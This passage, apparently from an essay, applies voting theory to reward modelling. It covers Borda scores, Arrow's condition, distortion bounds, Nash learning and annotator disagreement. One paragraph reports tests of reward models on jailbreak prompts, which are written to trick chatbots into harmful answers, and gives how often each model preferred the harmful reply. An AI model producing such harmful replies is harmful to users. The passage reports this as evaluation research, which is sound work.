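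Differences in skill also matter. Young describes a central bank committee on which two members have been right about inflation 90% of the time and the other three 60% of the time. If all five votes count equally and the members err independently, the majority is right about 88% of the time, which is worse than asking one of the better members alone. Ignoring the weaker members isn't the best solution either, because their judgements still carry some information. The most accurate rule gives each member a weight of

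$$\log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is that member's competence. This gives each of the better members about 5.4 times the weight of each weaker one and raises accuracy to about 93%. The usual reward-model loss counts every comparison equally, so an expert's correction of a false claim has the same weight as a careless click. To set better weights, a developer would have to know how often each annotator is right, which requires some way of establishing the right answers.

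### Ranking three or more outputs

Developers often ask people to compare several outputs for the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, had contractors rank up to nine at a time. With three or more options, majorities can contradict each other. Young takes the votes of 60 people from an example of Condorcet's and supposes that they are judging which of three policies cuts crime most per dollar: more police ($a$), longer prison sentences ($b$) or training for ex-convicts ($c$).

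| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| $a$ against $b$ | $a$ wins, 33 to 27 |
| $b$ against $c$ | $b$ wins, 42 to 18 |
| $c$ against $a$ | $c$ wins, 35 to 25 |

This is a cycle, and it can happen even if every voter's ranking is consistent. There may be no mistake if the votes express preferences, but if the policies have a true order of effectiveness, at least one of the three majorities must be wrong.

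Condorcet treated the cycle as a problem of estimation. Assume that each voter judges any pair correctly with the same probability $p$, above one half, and that all these judgements are independent. If the true ranking is $a$, $b$, $c$, the probability of the votes is proportional to

$$p^{33}(1-p)^{27} \times p^{42}(1-p)^{18} \times p^{25}(1-p)^{35} = p^{100}(1-p)^{80}$$

The exponent of 100 is the number of individual pairwise votes that agree with the ranking, which Young calls the ranking's support. Because $p$ is larger than $1-p$, the votes are most probable under the ranking with the most support.

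| Ranking, best first | Pairwise votes that agree with it |
|---|---|
| $b, c, a$ | 27 + 42 + 35 = 104 |
| $a, b, c$ | 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 |
| $b, a, c$ | 27 + 42 + 25 = 94 |
| $c, a, b$ | 33 + 18 + 35 = 86 |
| $c, b, a$ | 27 + 18 + 35 = 80 |
| $a, c, b$ | 33 + 18 + 25 = 76 |

The estimate is $b, c, a$. It contradicts the narrowest of the three majorities, the 33 people who put $a$ above $b$. The runner-up, $a, b, c$, is still a serious possibility, because with a competence of 0.6 the votes are only $1.5^4$, or about 5, times as likely under $b, c, a$.

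Condorcet solved the case of three options but seems to have become confused when there were more. In work published in 1986 and 1988, Young reconstructed the general solution. For any number of options, the most likely ranking $R$ is the one with the greatest support $s(R)$, because the probability of the votes is proportional to

$$p^{\,s(R)}(1-p)^{M-s(R)}$$

where $M$ is the total number of pairwise votes. The mathematician John Kemeny had proposed the same rule in 1959.

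The assumptions behind this solution are strong. The model treats a voter's judgements about different pairs as independent, which Young concedes is open to question. Somebody who puts $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$ will nearly always put $a$ above $c$. The model also assumes that voters are as reliable on near ties as on obvious cases. Later researchers have let accuracy rise with the distance between two options in the true ranking, which seems closer to how people compare texts.

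### Finding the single best output

A developer may only want to know which output is best. The output at the top of the most likely ranking may not be the one most likely to be best, because an output's chance of being best is the sum of the probabilities of every ranking that puts it first.

Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's rival at the French Academy of Sciences, had proposed a simpler method in 1770. Each option's score is the total number of pairwise votes it wins against all the others. Ranking options by this score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. In the crime example, $b$ scores 27 + 42 = 69, $a$ scores 58 and $c$ scores 53.

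This rule picks the option most likely to be best when voters are only slightly better than chance. Suppose all rankings are equally plausible before the vote, and write $\lambda$ for $p/(1-p)$. The chance that option $x$ is best is proportional to

$$\sum_{R \text{ with } x \text{ first}} \lambda^{s(R)}$$

If $\lambda = 1+\epsilon$ for a very small $\epsilon$, each term is close to $1 + \epsilon\, s(R)$. The option most likely to be best is then the one whose rankings have the highest average support. The two rankings with $b$ first have support of 104 and 94, which average 99. The averages for $a$ and $c$ are 88 and 83. Each average is 30 more than the option's Borda score, because the 60 votes between the other two options add an average of 30. Ranking the options by Borda score therefore ranks them by their chance of being best.

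Both methods put $b$ first here, but they pick different winners in an example that Condorcet devised to discredit Borda. Eighty-one voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul 41 to 40 and Jack 60 to 21, so he wins both his comparisons. Paul beats Jack by more, 69 to 12, which gives him a Borda score of 109 to Peter's 101. Condorcet thought it absurd to rank Paul first, since votes about Jack have no bearing on whether Peter is better than Paul.

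Whether those votes are relevant depends on how voters make mistakes. If voters judge every pair with the same accuracy, as in Condorcet's model, and that accuracy is 60%, Peter is about 1.5 times as likely as Paul to be the best candidate. Paul is more likely than Peter to be the best only if accuracy is below about 51.5%.

*Voting rules as statistical estimators* (Pivato, 2011) describes another model, which Young proposed in 1986. Voters pick the best option over any other with probability $p$, and choose at random between any two of the others. An option's chance of being best is then proportional to $p/(1-p)$ raised to the power of its Borda score. If $p$ is 0.6, this ratio is 1.5, so Paul's eight extra points make him $1.5^8$, or about 26, times as likely as Peter to be best.

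Both calculations use the same votes and the same competence, but they give different answers because they make different assumptions about errors. The 81 votes alone can't show which assumption is right. Neither fits annotators especially well, since annotators can surely tell a mediocre output from a terrible one and find some pairs harder than others. The choice matters in practice because, under the assumptions that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, a reward model also ranks outputs by their Borda scores.

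### Which voting rules work as estimates

Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, started with voting rules already in use and looked for a noise model, or pattern of voter errors, under which each rule would give the most likely correct answer. They required voters to err independently and follow the same error pattern. Without independence, every rule would qualify trivially, because one could assume that combinations of votes leading it to a wrong answer never occur.

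| Rule | How it works | Estimates the best option? | Estimates the full ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, including Borda and plurality | Points for each place in a voter's ranking | Yes | Yes |
| Single transferable vote | Repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Counts pairwise wins minus pairwise defeats | No | No |
| Maximin | Judges each option by its worst pairwise result | No | No |
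| Ranked pairs | Accepts pairwise results from the largest down, skipping any that conflict with earlier ones | No | No |
| Bucklin | Finds how far down the rankings an option must go to get majority support | No | No |

The proof for scoring rules assumes that, if $w$ is the best option, a voter gives it $s$ points with probability proportional to $2^s$. Because voters are independent, the probability of all their votes together is proportional to 2 to the power of $w$'s total points. The option with the most points therefore makes the votes most probable.

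Conitzer and Sandholm used a simple test to rule out the others. If one set of votes makes $a$ the most likely answer, and a separate set does too, the two sets together must also favour $a$. Single transferable vote fails this test. In their example, 13 voters put $b$ first six times, $a$ four times and $c$ three times. The rule drops $c$, whose votes transfer to $a$, and $a$ wins 7 to 6. A second group of 13 is the same with $b$ and $c$ swapped, so $a$ wins again. When all 26 votes are counted together, $b$ and $c$ have nine first places each and $a$ has eight, so the rule drops $a$ immediately. The rule therefore can't always pick the most likely answer under any model in which voters' errors are independent and identically distributed.

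Passing the test is a weak reason to use a rule, because rules that pass can rank the same options in opposite orders. In another of Young's examples, 21 voters rank three options. Plurality, which counts only first places, orders them $a, b, c$, with 8, 7 and 6 votes. Borda's rule orders them $c, b, a$, with scores of 26, 21 and 16. Each rule gives the right estimate for some pattern of errors, so a developer who uses one needs a reason to think that annotators err in that pattern.

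A noise model also doesn't prove that voters were estimating anything. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) states the theorem that a voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some noise model if and only if it maximises the voters' total utility for some utility function. In the proof for scoring rules, a vote that gives an option $s$ points multiplies that option's likelihood by $2^s$. One can also treat the $s$ points as the utility the voter would get from that option. Taking logarithms turns the product of the likelihoods into the sum of the utilities, so both methods choose the same winner.

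A simple majority vote between two outputs can also be justified in two ways. The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) justify it first as the only rule with certain desirable properties, then as the best estimate of a true ranking. Young calls the two approaches relativist and rationalist. A relativist looks for a fair compromise between people with different values, and a rationalist looks for the answer most likely to be true. Under suitable conditions both use the same method, so a developer can't tell from the method which of them is right about annotators.

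### When the correct answer differs between annotators

Ballots, like instructions to annotators, can be unclear about whether people should give a preference or a judgement that could be mistaken. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of the UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership, where voters could read the question of what the country "should" do either way.

As an intermediate possibility, *The Condorcet jury theorem and voter-specific truth* (List and Spiekermann, 2016) replaces the single correct answer with a separate one for each voter. That answer might be which option serves her interests or which one she would really prefer, and she can be wrong about either. An annotator who picks the fluent reply about the election because she believes its figures may have picked the reply that is worse for her. Nicholas Miller explored a similar extension of Condorcet's theorem in 1986.

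On this view, the answer that is correct for the group could be the one that is correct for most of its members. Suppose two replies explain how to fix a slow computer. Reply $A$ is more useful to beginners, who make up 60% of annotators, and reply $B$ to experts, who make up the other 40%. Each annotator chooses the reply that she thinks would help her more, and is right 75% of the time. The share who choose $A$ is

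$$0.60 \times 0.75 + 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.55$$

With enough annotators, the majority will almost certainly choose $A$, the better reply for most of them, even though nobody was trying to work out what would be best for the group. However, the reported split is closer to 50% than the real one because annotators on both sides make mistakes.

This result depends on beginners and experts being about equally good at judging which output is better for them. If beginners are right 60% of the time and experts 90%, the share who choose $A$ falls to $0.60 \times 0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.10 = 0.40$. The majority then picks $B$, even though $A$ is better for most people, and hiring more annotators makes that mistake more likely.

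Majority vote may also be the wrong standard. If $A$ saves each beginner a minute and $B$ saves each expert an hour, $B$ can do more good in total even if most users are beginners. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a standard that adds up how much each option is worth to each person. Under that standard, the correct answer for the group can differ from the correct answer for most of its members. A choice between $A$ and $B$ doesn't show how much each option is worth to the person choosing.

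A developer could instead ask annotators which reply most users would find more useful. That question has one correct answer for everybody, so Condorcet's original theorem applies, as do its problems with shared errors. In borderline cases, however, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators which output they themselves would rather receive. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats it as an open question whether groups find the collective truth more easily when members judge their own case or the group's.

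If annotators judge which reply is better for themselves, the correct answer for the group depends on who is in it. Replacing half of the beginners with experts would make $B$ the better reply for most annotators, even though neither reply has changed and nobody has changed their mind.

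## What a reward model computes when annotators want different things

If comparisons record preferences, annotators who disagree can all be right about what they want, so there are no errors for a larger crowd to cancel out. The reward model must still give each output a single score, so training combines people's preferences. The score is generally not an average of how much people value the output, and comparisons alone don't contain enough information to calculate that average.

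### Scores follow average win rates

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the criterion she applied, the day of the week and random lapses of judgement.

Their theorem covers a fixed set of outputs. It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give each output any score. Under those assumptions, the fitted scores put the outputs in order of their Borda scores. To see why, write $p(a,c)$ for the share of choices that favour $a$ over $c$, and $r_a$ for the score of $a$. Where the loss is smallest, its slope is zero, which requires for every output $a$ that

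$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the scores predict for $a$, and the right side adds up its actual win rates. If $a$ has a higher score than $b$, then $a$ has a higher predicted win rate than $b$ against each of the other outputs, and a predicted win rate above 50% against $b$, so its predicted total is higher. Since predicted and actual totals are equal, $a$ also has the higher actual total, and therefore the higher Borda score.

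The fit matches only these totals, not the win rate for each pair. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three outputs $A, B, C$, the other 40% rank them $B, C, A$, and everyone always chooses the output they rank higher. Solving the equations gives scores of 0.31 for $B$, 0 for $A$ and −1.24 for $C$.

| Comparison | Actual share choosing the first output | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
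| $A$ against $B$ | 60% | 42% |
| $A$ against $C$ | 60% | 78% |
| $B$ against $C$ | 100% | 82% |

In both columns, $B$'s win rates add up to 1.4 and $A$'s to 1.2, so $B$ gets the higher score even though most annotators prefer $A$ to $B$. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because no set of scores can reproduce all three win rates.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem in a simulation in which each output is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. All simulated annotators value an output below 0.8 at $a$. From 0.8 up, half value it at $2a$ and half at zero. The average value of every output is therefore $a$, so a reward model that learned averages would give the highest scores to outputs near 1. But an output just above 0.8 wins only about 45% of its comparisons, the same as an output at 0.35. The fitted reward model's scores closely followed the win rates rather than the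 averages.

They also trained language models as reward models on Bai and colleagues' comparisons, some of which concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. A reward model could often predict the criterion from the prompt, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, one trained only on harmlessness did so in 3.7%, and one trained on both did so in 25.1%. This is good evidence that hidden context affects real reward models. It doesn't test Borda's rule specifically, since many ways of mixing two criteria would give a figure between the other two.

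### How a third output changes the order of two

If nobody had generated $C$, annotators would have compared only $A$ and $B$, and $A$ would have scored higher, so the order of $A$ and $B$ depends on whether $C$ was generated.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that a group's ranking of two options may depend only on how its members rank those two. The totals can violate this condition. Suppose the 40% who rank the outputs $B, C, A$ come to like $C$ less and now rank them $B, A, C$. Nobody has changed their mind about $A$ and $B$, but $A$ now beats $C$ every time, so its total rises to 1.6 and it overtakes $B$. Condorcet made an early version of the same objection when he complained that votes about Jack shouldn't decide between Peter and Paul.

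Reward models aren't unusual in breaking this condition. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, a method can meet the condition, respect unanimous preferences, and turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking only if it always follows one person. Majority voting on each pair, for example, meets the condition but can produce cycles. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference-learning methods apply particular voting rules even when their designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

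In an election, the alternatives are at least candidates who chose to stand. In RLHF they are whatever a language model happened to generate, and how often each one appears matters too. In the example, $A$ regains first place if $C$ makes up less than a fifth of the outputs that annotators compare. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the separate reward model, has the same sensitivity. They imagine two equally common types of user who value three responses as follows:

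| Response | Value to first type | Value to second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When $y_3$ makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, the method ranks $y_2$ first. At 4%, it ranks $y_1$ first. Such a small change is enough because the win rates are very close, but unlimited data doesn't remove the effect.

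Votes about $C$ can be useful evidence of quality, depending on how annotators err. But if comparisons record preferences, it is harder to justify letting the number of times a language model produced $C$ affect whose preference between $A$ and $B$ prevails.

### What comparisons leave out

Averaging people's utilities would avoid Arrow's problem, because the average for $A$ doesn't depend on $C$. But averaging requires knowing how strongly people prefer one output to another, which comparisons don't record.

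Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This change slightly improves the service for most users but badly harms the students who need the money.

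Suppose 80% of users gain 1 when the chatbot leaves out the grant, and the other 20%, the poorer students, lose 10. The average effect is $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$, so leaving it out does more harm than good. If users always choose what they prefer, leaving it out still wins 80% of comparisons and gets a score 1.39 higher. The gap would be the same if the poorer students lost 0.1 instead of 10.

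The reward model can make this mistake even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average. In another of their examples, 60% of people value $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value $b$ at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values $c$ at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority agrees with that order on every pair. But $a$ wins 60% of the time against each rival, so its win rates add up to 1.2. Since $b$ wins 40% of the time against $a$ and 90% against $c$, its win rates add up to 1.3, and the reward model puts it first.

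Using a different formula on the same data wouldn't solve the problem in general. Suppose everyone values $a$ at 0, and half of annotators value $b$ at 3 and half at −1. The average for $b$ is 1, so $b$ is better. If the halves instead value $b$ at 1 and −3, the average is −1, so $a$ is better. Annotators split 50–50 in both cases, so any method that learns only from anonymous comparisons must give the same answer in both and will be wrong in at least one.

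Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the order does match the averages if people's departures from the average are independent across outputs and equally spread out for each output. Random lapses of attention might meet these conditions, but the college example doesn't, because opinions about the grant vary far more in strength than opinions about most other content.

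### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad the loss can get. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output, and makes choices according to a Bradley–Terry model of her own:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))\big)$$

$\beta$ is the same for everybody and sets how closely choices follow utilities. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ that weights the drift penalty in RLHF.) When $\beta$ is near zero, people choose almost at random, and as it grows, they more reliably choose the output they prefer. If someone would choose the best possible output over the worst possible one 99% of the time, $\beta$ is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6.

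A method's *distortion* is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the method delivers}}$$

for the population on which the method does worst, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 3 means that the method can deliver as little as a third of what was possible.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

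$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.34 when $\beta$ is 4.6, and close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. The proof uses a population with hidden enthusiasts. Suppose 2.3% of users value one particular output at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 97.7% value that output at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The enthusiasts choose their favourite 99% of the time, and everyone else chooses it about 48.9% of the time, so overall it wins half its comparisons. All the other pairs also split evenly. The favourite has an average utility of 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for every other output, but nothing in the comparisons distinguishes it.

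The loss comes from the S-shape of the logistic curve. A utility gap of 1 is a hundred times larger than a gap of 0.01, but it moves the win rate away from 50% by only about 43 times as much. If each user supplied several comparisons, a method might identify the enthusiasts from their pattern of answers. Even then, the lower bound applies to any method that, like most sensible voting rules, avoids favouring an output that loses to every other output by majority vote.

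Annotators' inconsistency helps show how strong their preferences are. If people always picked what they preferred, their choices would carry no information about strength, and in older work that assumes this, Borda's rule has infinite distortion. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people are more consistent when their preferences are stronger, so win rates carry some information about strength. This only works if annotators are inconsistent because their preferences are weak, as the model assumes. If their answers change because of a question's wording or an output's position on the screen, that inconsistency doesn't show how strong their preferences are.

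Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with an alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*. The bounds below are for large $\beta$.

| Method | Free to choose any output | Must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without limit if the two outputs in a pair aren't drawn independently |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |

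RLHF does much worse in the last column because its scores may be least accurate for the outputs it has to choose between. In an example with $\beta = 4.6$ and three outputs, 96% of users value $Z$ at 1, $X$ at 0.22 and $Y$ at 0, while the other 4% value $Y$ at 1 and the rest at 0. Copies of $Z$ make up 99% of the outputs that annotators compare, and $X$ and $Y$ make up half a per cent each. Nearly all the evidence about $X$ and $Y$ therefore comes from comparisons with $Z$, which $Y$ wins 4.9% of the time and $X$ only 4.6%. The reward model scores $Y$ above $X$, although users would choose $X$ over $Y$ 70% of the time. If the starting model almost never produces $Z$, and the limit on drift keeps $Z$ rare, training will favour $Y$, with an average utility of 0.04, over $X$, with 0.21.

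That example requires the mix of outputs that annotators compare to be very different from the mix the starting model produces. Developers often draw the compared outputs from that model or a similar one, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two mixes are the same. Their figures are also worst cases, not estimates of what existing chatbots lose. A ratio of utilities depends on where zero is set on the scale. Adding 0.5 to utilities of 0.1 and 0.3 changes nobody's choices but cuts the ratio between them from 3 to 1.33.

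The same bounds apply to leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, users submit a prompt and choose between replies from two anonymous language models, and the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to their choices. The top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful on average than one ranked below it. Gölz and colleagues also worry that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because uneven sampling can make the distortion worse.

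### Nash learning as a voting rule

Nash learning treats the choice of output as a game between two players instead of giving each output a score. Each player names an output, and her payoff is the share of people who prefer it minus the share who prefer her opponent's. The method looks for an equilibrium, which is a mixture of outputs that no other mixture beats on average. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries, and the economist Peter Fishburn studied it in 1984.

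If one output beats every other by majority vote, the rule always picks it. In the example where annotators split 60% to 40%, it picks $A$ with or without $C$. When majorities form a cycle, the rule randomises. For the 60 votes on crime policy that Young borrowed from Condorcet, it picks police with probability 60%, longer sentences with 25% and training with 15%. Against a policy drawn with these probabilities, each policy's expected vote margin is zero.

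The reason it achieves the best possible distortion is fairly simple. The equilibrium mixture wins at least half its comparisons against any alternative, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that the rate at which $x$ beats $y$ satisfies

$$p(x,y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac14\,\bar u(x) - \ell\,\bar u(y)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}$$

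where $\bar u$ is average utility. If $x$ is the equilibrium mixture and $y$ the best alternative, the left side is at least zero, so $\bar u(y)$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times $\bar u(x)$. That factor equals the lower bound. Their proof for Borda's rule has to use the inequality twice, which squares the factor, to about 5.5 when $\beta$ is 4.6.

Nash learning wouldn't have helped the students who need the Pell Grant, because with only two options it favors the one the majority prefers, as a reward model does.

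### Annotators who answer strategically

If a score combines preferences, annotators who care about the result have a reason to misreport theirs. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this is a familiar weakness of Borda's rule. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rank the outputs $A, B, C$, but $B$ wins. If slightly more than a third of them falsely claim to prefer $C$ to $B$, $B$'s total falls below $A$'s total of 1.2, and their first choice, $A$, wins.

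To do this, annotators would need some idea of how others will vote and a reason to care about the finished model. Contractors who label thousands of unrelated pairs probably have neither, but an organised group of users who send feedback on a public chatbot might have both.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for strategyproof methods, in which nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. One is a random dictatorship, which answers each query the way a randomly chosen person would want. A single model can reproduce the effects of this lottery, at least approximately, so developers needn't run it each time. But a random dictatorship can be very bad for average utility. When a few people care a great deal and a large majority mildly disagrees, the answer nearly always follows the majority's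 weak preference, and the distortion has no upper limit.

They also prove that ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof. The proof assumes that utilities are a weighted sum of known features, that annotators always choose what they prefer, and that training and deployment involve the same mix of questions. It also assumes that the finished model chooses between two options at random, in the proportions its scores predict. Under that last assumption, a false answer about $B$ and $C$ mostly makes the model worse at choosing between $B$ and $C$. The manipulation above works because training favours the single output with the highest score, so a small change in the totals can change the winner. Which case is closer to a real system depends on how hard developers optimise against the reward model.

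Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied their methods to human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The pattern that makes random dictatorship disastrous didn't occur in any of the four datasets, and random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare. Some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses did worse than they would have if the model had chosen at random. This happened under RLHF, random dictatorship and even when the model maximised average utility.

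### Protecting individuals and groups

A developer who wants to prevent such losses can set a minimum level of utility for each person or group. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise average utility subject to this floor, which amounts to giving extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below it. On the chatbot data, a stricter floor lowered the average more, mostly because of what it took to accommodate a small number of people. Anonymous comparisons aren't enough for this method, because the developer has to estimate what each person or group wants.

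In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) drop the requirement that everyone receive the same output. If half of users value only the first of two outputs and half value only the second, giving everyone the same output or the same mixture of the two yields an average utility of 0.5, but choosing the output by the user's group can raise the average to 1. People belong to several groups at once, however, so training a separate model for every combination of $K$ groups could require up to $2^K$ models, each with little data.

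Their method trains one model that takes group membership as input. With enough data, it achieves the best possible distortion bound within every listed group at once, even if each user supplies only one comparison. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite output and the limit on drift allows the model to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is very different from judging open-ended text. The method also requires the developer to decide in advance which groups count.

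### Borda's rule as a compromise

Standard RLHF therefore doesn't faithfully average what annotators want, though its defenders could reply that an average isn't obviously the right aim. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an output's Borda score is its average percentile: the share of outputs that each annotator ranks below it, averaged over annotators. Every annotator's ranking counts equally, however strongly they feel. That was bad for the students who needed the grant, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme wishes, and the researchers warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

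Borda's rule also tends to favour outputs that most people find acceptable. Shirali and colleagues consider this a fault and call it mediocrity promotion. In their example, three equally common types of user want a summary. The first values a long one at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium, but medium ranks first because it wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since a medium summary has some value for every user, while a long or short one has none for two thirds of them.

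Shirali and colleagues give an argument for averages that doesn't depend on such cases. Adding 5 to all of one type's values would change none of their choices but could change which type is worst off, so a rule that helps the worst off has no definite answer. They prove that, under mild conditions, weighted averages are the only rules that avoid this problem while scoring each output from people's values for that output alone. Borda's rule also avoids it, but does so by using people's values for the other outputs too, which makes it sensitive to the sample.

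The researchers illustrate this sensitivity with a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each of the four answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Borda's rule ranked the third of these answers first, although it was each group's second or third choice, while "not at all likely" scored highest on average. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the winner under Borda's rule. The researchers selected this question, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen, though they found similar ones in other Pew surveys. A developer who defends Borda's rule as a fair compromise would also have to justify the choice of sampled outputs.

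## Telling error from disagreement

When 30 annotators out of 100 reject the output that the other 70 choose, a developer could treat the 30 answers as mistakes and follow the majority, or treat them as preferences and take them into account. The right choice depends on why the 30 chose differently, which comparisons don't record.

### Three explanations for one split

Suppose a large group of annotators compares outputs $A$ and $B$, and 70% choose $A$. At least three situations would produce this result:

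- *Random slips.* $A$ is better and everyone sees the same gap in quality, but each annotator picks the wrong output 30% of the time because her attention lapses.
- *Different wants.* 70% of annotators want what $A$ offers and 30% want what $B$ offers. Nobody is mistaken.
- *A stable mistake.* $A$ is better by a standard that everyone accepts, but 30% of annotators hold a false belief that makes $B$ look better.

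| | Random slips | Different wants | Stable mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who choose $A$ | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fitted score gap, $\ln(0.7/0.3)$ | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance that two annotators agree | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Chance that one annotator repeats her answer | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Share who choose $A$ once everyone knows the facts | 70% | 70% | 100% |

Ordinary comparison data include only the share, the gap and the agreement between annotators, and these are the same in all three situations. More annotators would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not explain it.

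### Asking the same person again

An annotator who errs at random 30% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. An annotator who prefers output $B$, or wrongly believes that $B$ is better, picks it every time. Repeating the question therefore separates random error from lasting differences between people.

Real data probably contain both, and repeated answers show how much of each. Write $J_1$ for the chance that a randomly chosen annotator picks $A$ both times, and $J_2$ for the chance that she picks $A$ and then $B$. Shirali and colleagues use the quantity

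$$J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2$$

which is the variance, across people, in the chance of choosing $A$. Random slips give $0.49 - 0.70^2 = 0$. Different wants and a stable mistake both give $0.70 - 0.70^2 = 0.21$, the highest value possible with a 70/30 split. If annotators repeated their answers 79% of the time, the result would be 0.105, so half of the variation would come from lasting differences between people.

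Shirali and colleagues prove that most practical learning methods can't use anonymous comparisons to estimate how much people's preferences vary. A developer who knows which answers came from the same person can estimate this, even if nobody judges the same pair twice. The method trains a model to predict how often one person makes two particular choices, then gives it the same pair twice. They use the estimate to correct Direct Preference Optimization, and in a simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the trained model towards outputs with a higher average value. The correction would also treat a mistake someone makes consistently as a preference and include it in the average.

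These calculations assume that an annotator's two answers are related only through her lasting view. If she remembers her first answer, she will look more consistent than she is. If her understanding of the task changes between rounds, she will look less consistent, even though the change isn't random error.

Two studies of other kinds of annotation found opposite patterns. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators judged some of the same images again after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.788 with their old ones, while different annotators' scores correlated at 0.673 across the dataset, so some of the differences between people were stable. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their original scores had barely correlated with each other. Their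 new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores. Both had changed in a similar direction, perhaps because they had developed a clearer shared idea of the task.

Few researchers ask the same annotator to judge the same item twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing that found only 56 that reported doing so. It also notes that researchers have no agreed rule for how long to wait between rounds.

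### Separating a stable mistake from a different value

Where an independent standard exists, it can show whether the 30% who consistently choose $B$ are wrong or want something else, which repeating the comparison can't do. If the annotators chose the fluent reply about the US election because they believed its figures, an official count of electors shows that their belief was false, though the count settles only whether the figures are accurate.

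A developer could ask the annotators for their reasons. One might say she chose the fluent reply because it gave the exact number of electors, which points to a mistake. Another might say a rough outline with bad figures helps more than no outline, which points to different priorities. These explanations are useful but not fully reliable. In Wu's experiment with swapped responses, about a fifth of the justifications fitted the text the person had originally rejected.

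The developer could also give everyone the correct figures and ask again. Annotators who switch were probably relying on wrong figures. Those who don't switch may value something else, or may not believe the correction. Discussion among annotators can bring out facts and arguments that the developer hadn't thought to supply, but people also change their answers to end a dispute or to defer to a confident colleague.

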